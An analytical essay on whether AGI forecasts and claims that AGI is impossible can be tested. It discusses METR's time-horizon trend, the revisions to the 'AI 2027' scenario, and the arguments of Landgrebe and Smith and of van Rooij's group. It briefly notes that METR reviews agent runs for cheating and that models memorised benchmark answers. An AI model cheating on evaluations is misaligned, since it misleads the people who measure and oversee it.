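Even short-range forecasts by specialists have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published her predictions for 2026 on January 14. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative.

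Simon and Musk predicted machines that could match or beat people at everything, whereas Steinhardt's forecasters and Cotra predicted progress on particular kinds of task. Passing a test is usually easier than acquiring the broad ability it is meant to represent. So even though test scores have risen faster than forecast, this doesn't show that AGI will also arrive sooner than forecast.

### METR's time horizon

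The trend recent forecasters have relied on most is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

1. METR hires professionals, mostly graduates of leading universities with about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length, and uses estimates for tasks that lack reliable times.
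2. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

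The horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. That trend implied a definite figure for November 2026, 20 months later:

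$$1 \text{ hour} \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7 \text{ hours}$$

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models that month and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The original trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027.

This comparison is imperfect because METR has changed its tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and raised the number at least eight hours long from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. By May, the best models could do so many of the tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of tasks.

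But the trend had sped up before METR introduced the newest tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The seven-month trend implied about three hours by then, below the bottom of that range.

The doubling time seems less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in those times, and every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, which would make those tasks look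 shorter than they are. This possible bias remains untested.

People who expected the trend to speed up or slow down have had mixed results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon little more than a quarter as long, and he lengthened his timelines. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not come by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

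### What the time horizon leaves out

A time horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours. Agents usually finish much faster, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for that long. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do a day's work in every profession, because METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses ones that a program can score. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons there are often very different.

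A success rate of 50 percent is also a low bar for work that people depend on. Marcus makes this point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* about Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was about 16 hours at 50 percent success. According to Naam, its horizon at 80 percent success was about four hours, a quarter as long, which is what the formula gives if β is one. The same curve would put the 99 percent horizon at less than ten minutes. METR has not measured horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks.

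In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out other differences between the tasks and real jobs, several of which METR had listed itself. In the tasks, the agent never has to deal with other agents, it seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and its mistakes rarely do lasting damage. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence on whether AI could soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because some knowledge workers do write software to a clear specification. But the differences make it risky to treat hours on the graph as hours of work in a real job.

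Figures from inside the companies give an idea of how risky this is. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour ones. A METR-style curve fitted to those two points reaches 50 percent at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of 27 hours. Much of that gap may arise because METR times professionals who start each task without prior context, as new hires would. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster.

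The gap is wider if the agent has to be more reliable. For 80 percent success, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer. He also argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures for March were 23 and 13 percent, which suggest a 50 percent horizon of roughly 50 minutes. If so, the horizon doubled about every five months between March and October. This estimate rests on only two data points, but it would mean that progress on real research tasks was slower than on METR's newest tasks and faster than the original seven-month trend.

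Tasks that call for judgement are harder to score, and models do worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. In Epoch AI's experiment, models likewise failed to match a training method that people had invented.

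### The milestones of "AI 2027"

The most detailed dated forecast of AGI is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all the programming at a leading AI company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the single most likely year for the scenario, but that his median was later, as were the other authors' medians. Someone might give 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less, so the most likely year can still be unlikely. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the scenario will have been wrong, but a forecast of that sort will have lost little credibility.

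The scenario also contained many predictions for 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with what happened.

| Prediction | Outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | It reached about $20 billion | Slightly early |
| AI personal assistants appear in mid-2025 but attract few regular users | OpenAI launched one in July, and it struggled to win users | On time |
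| Time horizons at 80 percent success lengthen rapidly | They lengthened at 1.04 times the intended pace, but 0.66 times the pace on the published graph, which contained an error | On time or late |
| Investors value OpenAI at $500 billion in June 2025 | They did by October | Up to four months late |
| A model scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5 percent, up from 72 | Late |
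| Companies carry out much larger training runs | Probably none was much larger than GPT-4.5's | Not by early 2026 |
| AI speeds up AI research more and more | The estimate for the end of 2025 was about what the authors had originally assumed for the start of the scenario | Not by the end of 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario places the rise from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 to 33 months become 32 to 51, so the rise would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026, they raised their estimate of the pace from about 65 percent to about 75 percent.

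The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and the building of data centres. By the authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17 percent of the amount they had predicted. This was a good objection, because in the scenario AI's contribution to research turns steady progress into an explosion. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which Second Thoughts had put at 80 percent of the prediction, had since exceeded the prediction. But revenue could grow quickly even if AI did nothing to speed up research.

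In November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up research progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later.

### Whether the revisions followed the evidence

The authors' own dates have moved repeatedly, in both directions.

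| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the likeliest single year for the scenario's main events, median later | Median later than 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Superhuman AI researcher in about 2030 |
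| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | The same |

The dates in the table are medians unless labelled otherwise. An automated coder is an easier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, so the dates from August onwards can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

The AI Futures Project has done fairly well by Lakatos's test. It published its misses and the error in its graph, and it moved its dates later before moving them earlier. Each revision also made predictions that new evidence could count against, and METR's estimate did count against the August forecast.

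The authors' use of the failed model is less convincing. They kept it and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. Discarding simulations that conflict with new data is a legitimate way to update a forecast, but the remaining simulations were very improbable under the original model. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, these simulations may be wrong in the same way. The authors offer several explanations for the model's failure but say they could not reach strong conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast of 2027 does not depend on the model alone.

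The revisions will count as progressive in Lakatos's sense if their new predictions come true. The most important one has a deadline at the end of 2027. People will learn much less from the other November prediction, which gives AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 35 percent will get a Brier score of 0.12 and one who said 65 percent will get 0.42, and neither score would be remarkable.

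Outsiders can see that the November revision followed METR's report but can't check much of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

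Naam offers other explanations for at least part of the acceleration. One is that Anthropic started behind its rivals and may have sped up partly by catching up with them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Neither explanation rules out a large contribution from AI. But a company cannot keep catching up once it leads, so anyone projecting the recent rate forward needs to know how much of it came from catching up.

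In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that progress has accelerated but still thinks the forecasters have overshot. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He mainly complains that people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had already been reporting faster progress. If he is right, the jump in November reflects how slowly forecasters reacted as well as how quickly AI improved.

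### The shape of the curve

The AI Futures Project's older model of when AI would take over programming relied on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the one before.

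Together, these two uncertainties can change the forecast substantially. Suppose horizons start at 27 hours in November 2026 and an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Reaching that takes a little over six doublings. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in about 22 months, in September 2028. If each doubling after the first takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it takes about 17 months, until the spring of 2028.

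Now suppose that no finite horizon is enough. With a constant doubling time, the automated coder never arrives. With shrinking doublings, the total time is

$$3.6 + 3.6(0.9) + 3.6(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{3.6}{1 - 0.9} = 36 \text{ months}$$

so the horizon passes every finite length by November 2029. The forecast then depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and the measurements can't settle that yet. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that runs off to infinity. Horizons have grown faster since then, but a one-off change from a slow trend to a fast one would look much the same so far.

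In August 2026, the group switched to a method it prefers, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The group estimates how quickly the extra speed is doubling and extends that trend to the level expected of an automated coder. This avoids choosing a horizon, but someone still has to choose the level, and the data come partly from programmers' own impressions.

### Too few results to judge by

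Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. With 25 independent forecasts at 30 percent, luck typically moves the share that come true by about nine percentage points, so 25 are barely enough to tell a true rate of 30 percent from one of 50 percent. AGI can arrive only once, so forecasts of its arrival can't provide the many independent outcomes needed to check a forecaster's calibration.

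Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts and of independent checks on influential models among the field's main weaknesses. They recommend collecting forecasts of intermediate milestones and comparing the models' predictions with outcomes as they become known.

"AI 2027" supplied plenty of milestones, but they were not independent. If AI progress is slower than expected, benchmark scores, time horizons and research speed will probably all be late together, so a dozen late milestones may amount to only one or two separate errors. The overall grade also depends on how the results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories, but at a median of 84 percent when they counted every prediction separately. They explained why they preferred the lower, less flattering figures. Still, forecasters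 who grade themselves have to make many such choices, which is one reason to want someone else to do the grading.

### Forecasts that attract money

Some critics argue that people predict AGI because the predictions bring in money. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype, which disappoints people when a product arrives, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague time in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so investors can go on believing it. The vagueness also lets investors with different hopes support the same technology, and lets a company change its plans without seeming to have failed.

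This is a plausible account of undated promises, but it fits "AI 2027" poorly. That forecast has dates, and its authors have published its failures and are asking companies to pause. A cynic could answer that warnings of superintelligence advertise the industry's products as well as any promise could. A forecaster's motives don't determine whether the forecast is true, but they are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, particularly when the company that stands to gain decides how much of it outsiders may see.

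Investment can also help a forecast come true. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's graph of AI time horizons to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a steady rate. Chip companies came to treat that rate as a target and invested enough to meet it. The newspaper reports that AI companies compete over their time horizons and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, hoping to keep the curve rising. If investors would have spent less without the graph, part of the trend exists because people believed in it. That wouldn't make the measurements wrong, but the trend could then slow sharply if investors lost confidence, even without a technical obstacle.

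A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. The November forecast in "AI 2027" is meant to persuade people to slow AI development, and it is conditional on there being no "substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies do slow down, the forecast will be void and nobody will learn whether it was right.

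## Whether the claim that AGI is impossible can be tested

Unlike the undated forecast that AGI will come, the claim that AGI is impossible can be refuted by a single example, but only if the people who make the claim would accept some system as an AGI. No amount of waiting can confirm the claim.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe argue that AI equal to or better than human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons (University at Buffalo, *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*). The book appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT (*In Our Own Image*, 2024). Landgrebe and Smith defended the claim against more recent evidence in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026).

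1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so data about their past may be a poor guide to their future.
3. A trained model is reliable only if the data it meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data, and non-ergodic processes break this condition.
4. So nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence, whether by writing equations or by training a network.
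5. Computers can only run models, so no computer will have general intelligence.

A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed range of possible states. A mechanical watch has many parts, but it is merely complicated, because explicit equations describe what it does.

A process is ergodic with respect to a quantity X if the average of X over one endless run equals its average across all possible runs:

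$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

X(t) is the value at time t, T is the length of the run and E[X] is the average across runs. The process is non-ergodic if the average over time differs from E[X] or does not converge as T grows. Landgrebe and Smith's example of ergodicity is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle. They say that heating or shaking the bottle makes the molecules' behaviour non-ergodic.

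They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble that they credit to Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average growth factor and the growth factor for a typical player are

$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05, \qquad \sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$$

Suppose many people start with $100 each. After two rounds, a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, yet three quarters of them have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, but someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money, so the average across players is a bad guide to whether to play.

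### From the gamble to the brain

The gamble is non-ergodic, as Landgrebe and Smith define the term, but very easy to model. Two numbers and a fair coin describe it completely, and a learner could estimate all of them after watching a few hundred rounds. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, because those lack its regularity. That may be true, but it makes their argument depend on a lack of regularity, which does not follow from the definition of non-ergodicity.

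Premise 3 is right that a good test score doesn't guarantee good performance once the data change, but a system can do well without a guarantee. Someone who learned to drive in Ohio may drive safely in Mumbai, though nothing guarantees it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people cope with non-ergodic surroundings, and even call this ability intelligence. As strict materialists, they don't attribute it to anything non-physical, so at least one kind of physical system can do what they say no machine will do.

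Their explanation is that nobody could obtain the necessary model. To simulate a brain from the laws of physics, researchers would need to know the initial state of about 10^26 particles and details of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. This is a strong objection to that method. They are also right about the limits of a theorem that some of their opponents cite. It shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, but not that training would find the right network.

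They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and so would not predict an open environment. But every person's life is one such trajectory. A machine that behaved like a particular person would be generally intelligent, even though it could not predict the future any better than that person.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that "cannot" in the book might mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. The book claims the second, and gives the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Mathematicians have proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, finds evidence in the book that existing methods fail. He also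 finds an appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would come. But he finds no proof that modeling complex systems is mathematically impossible.

Rapaport's other objection is that AGI doesn't require a model of the brain. A machine only has to reach the range of human ability, and it may do so by different means. He compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He also notes that people act on very incomplete models of the world. A balloonist, for example, doesn't need to know what each atom of gas is doing. This is coarse-graining again, and it works in much of science, which is a reason to doubt that complexity always rules out a useful model.

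Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument never required perfection. They say that people have no idea how to model even a parrot dealing with a new situation, at any level of exactness. This is a better argument than the one Rapaport attributes to them, but it assumes that engineers must understand an ability before they can build it. Developers did not work out how people translate or prove theorems before training networks that can do both. That method may still fall short of general intelligence, and Rapaport himself doubted in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT really understood anything, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

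### Benchmarks and other results

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability, and much of their argument is fair. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit contamination, leading models at first scored about 23 percent, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks are also harder, which explains some of the gap.

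Contamination inflates scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. The audit shows that the benchmark was unreliable, but only some of its findings suggest that the models were worse than they looked.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't establish their thesis. They call the thesis "modal and universal", meaning that it covers every machine anyone could ever build, whereas a benchmark fails for particular reasons.

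Some of the strongest evidence of ability now comes from open mathematical problems rather than benchmarks. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think that worked on 700 open conjectures from a database of Paul Erdős's problems. It found apparently new solutions to five, and mathematicians checked them. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis later in 2026 were far more important, and contamination cannot explain them.

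Landgrebe and Smith could reply, consistently with their theory, that mathematics has explicit rules, so success there is little evidence about open-ended situations. Their October essay also predicts that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. This is harder to reconcile with the two long proofs of VP ≠ VNP that models produced six weeks later, which nobody had written before. The prediction is false if it covers any new sequence, since even an ordinary long prompt is usually new. If it covers only sequences of a radically new kind, it needs a standard for how different a sequence must be, which Landgrebe and Smith don't give.

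### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, rather than relying on the physics of complex systems. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so human-like AI is possible in principle. But they claim that learning it from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required would grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no real computer could do it.

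They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A that does slightly better than chance:

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of someone who picks behaviours at random. If a person might do any of 4 things out of 100, the fraction is 4 percent. The length of a situation's description is n, and the margin ε(n) may shrink as n increases, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

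The proof works by contradiction.

1. Take a puzzle that consists of many inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which.
2. An earlier proof by Shuichi Hirahara shows that this puzzle is intractable. (It is NP-hard, and computer scientists generally assume that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.)
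3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could treat the puzzle's inputs as situations and its labels as behaviours, run her method several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If one of them beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second.
4. She would then have a fast solution to an intractable puzzle, so no such learning method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in step 3. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's labels can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. So a method might learn human behaviour but still fail on the puzzle. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

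Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that networks cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which they have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that its structure is hard to learn. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has shown this, not that the structure is easy to learn.

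This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. The proof's conclusion also fits badly with what language models do. Writing is human behaviour, and even the early models that Kaplan's group studied typically gave the correct next token a probability of several percent. A random choice among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01 percent of the time. Van Rooij's group could answer that intractability concerns how difficulty grows with complexity, so success at one level does not contradict it. But the group also writes that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If the group takes every success to show only that the test was too easy, no test result can count against the claim.

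Even a correct proof that machines cannot behave like people would not rule out AGI under most definitions, which require only that a machine perform as well as people do.

### Denials that are true by definition

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, uses the term "mimicry trap" for a pattern in which critics admit that a system performs well but, whatever it does, call the performance imitation and refuse to count it as evidence. The pattern is older than computers. In 1772, eighteen prominent Bostonians examined Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, because printers did not believe that she could have written her poems, and they confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that only the form of the error is comparable, not the wrong done to her.

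Gilestro's main modern example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi. As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, intelligence requires dealing with meanings, language models deal only with the form of texts, and so they are not intelligent. The conclusion follows from the premises, but nothing a model does could count against it unless Floridi says what a model would do differently if it dealt with meanings. Even if a denial of this kind is true, no predictions follow from it, so it gives no reason to doubt a forecast about what AI will be able to do.

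Gilestro argues that sceptics should say what evidence would make them concede. The evidence must come from a test that someone could actually carry out, a person or animal that passed it must also count as intelligent, and the sceptic must set the standard in advance. He thinks some doubts about language models can meet these conditions. Someone who says that the models lack goals of their own, or that their words have no connection to perception and action, can name experiments that would bear on the claim.

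Landgrebe and Smith make their claim that AGI is impossible only moderately testable. They suggest testing machines on continuously renewed material that developers have kept out of training and cannot optimise for, and they predict that machines will fail. This is close to a real test, though they give no pass mark. But elsewhere in the essay they are confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects the kind of reliability they are testing for without it becoming a target for optimisation. If they are right, they could attribute any success to optimisation, so the test could never count against their claim.

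### Sceptics who named a test

Critics of AI are often accused of raising their standards whenever a machine meets them, but the accusation is fair only if the same person set both the old standard and the new one. Many philosophers rejected the Turing test long before any machine passed a version of it, so they did not change their standard when judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. By contrast, Floridi's 2023 paper cited models' failures at simple mathematics and their inability to pass the Turing test, according to Gilestro. After models had largely overcome these failures, the objection shifted from what they do to how they do it.

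Landgrebe and Smith also set a standard for AGI in their book. In passages Rapaport quotes, they state that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. By July 2023, Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably responded appropriately, though without understanding. GPT-4.5 has since passed for human in most of its conversations in a Turing test. If Landgrebe and Smith reply that mastery means much more than a convincing chat, they would need to describe a conversation that a person could manage and a machine could not.

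People who bet have to settle such details beforehand. Barnett and Besiroglu, who doubted that AGI was close, lost their bet, and Marcus's bet with Brundage is still open. Both bets are about how soon machines will pass particular tests, which is a narrower question than whether AGI is possible. Someone who bets that AGI will never arrive could lose but could never win, because AGI might still arrive later. People who think AGI is impossible therefore have to bet on what machines will do by a set date.

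A sceptic could base one such bet on Landgrebe and Smith's premises. If models fail because the world drifts away from their training data, a model that gets no further training should fall further behind people over time. Every month for two years, an independent panel could write 200 practical problems about that month's events, such as a new tax rule or a shortage of some medicine. The model and a group of competent adults would get the same background documents. The sceptic might predict that people's lead over the model will grow by at least 15 percentage points between the first three months and the last three. If the lead stayed the same or shrank, that would count against premise 3, though AGI could still be impossible for some other reason.
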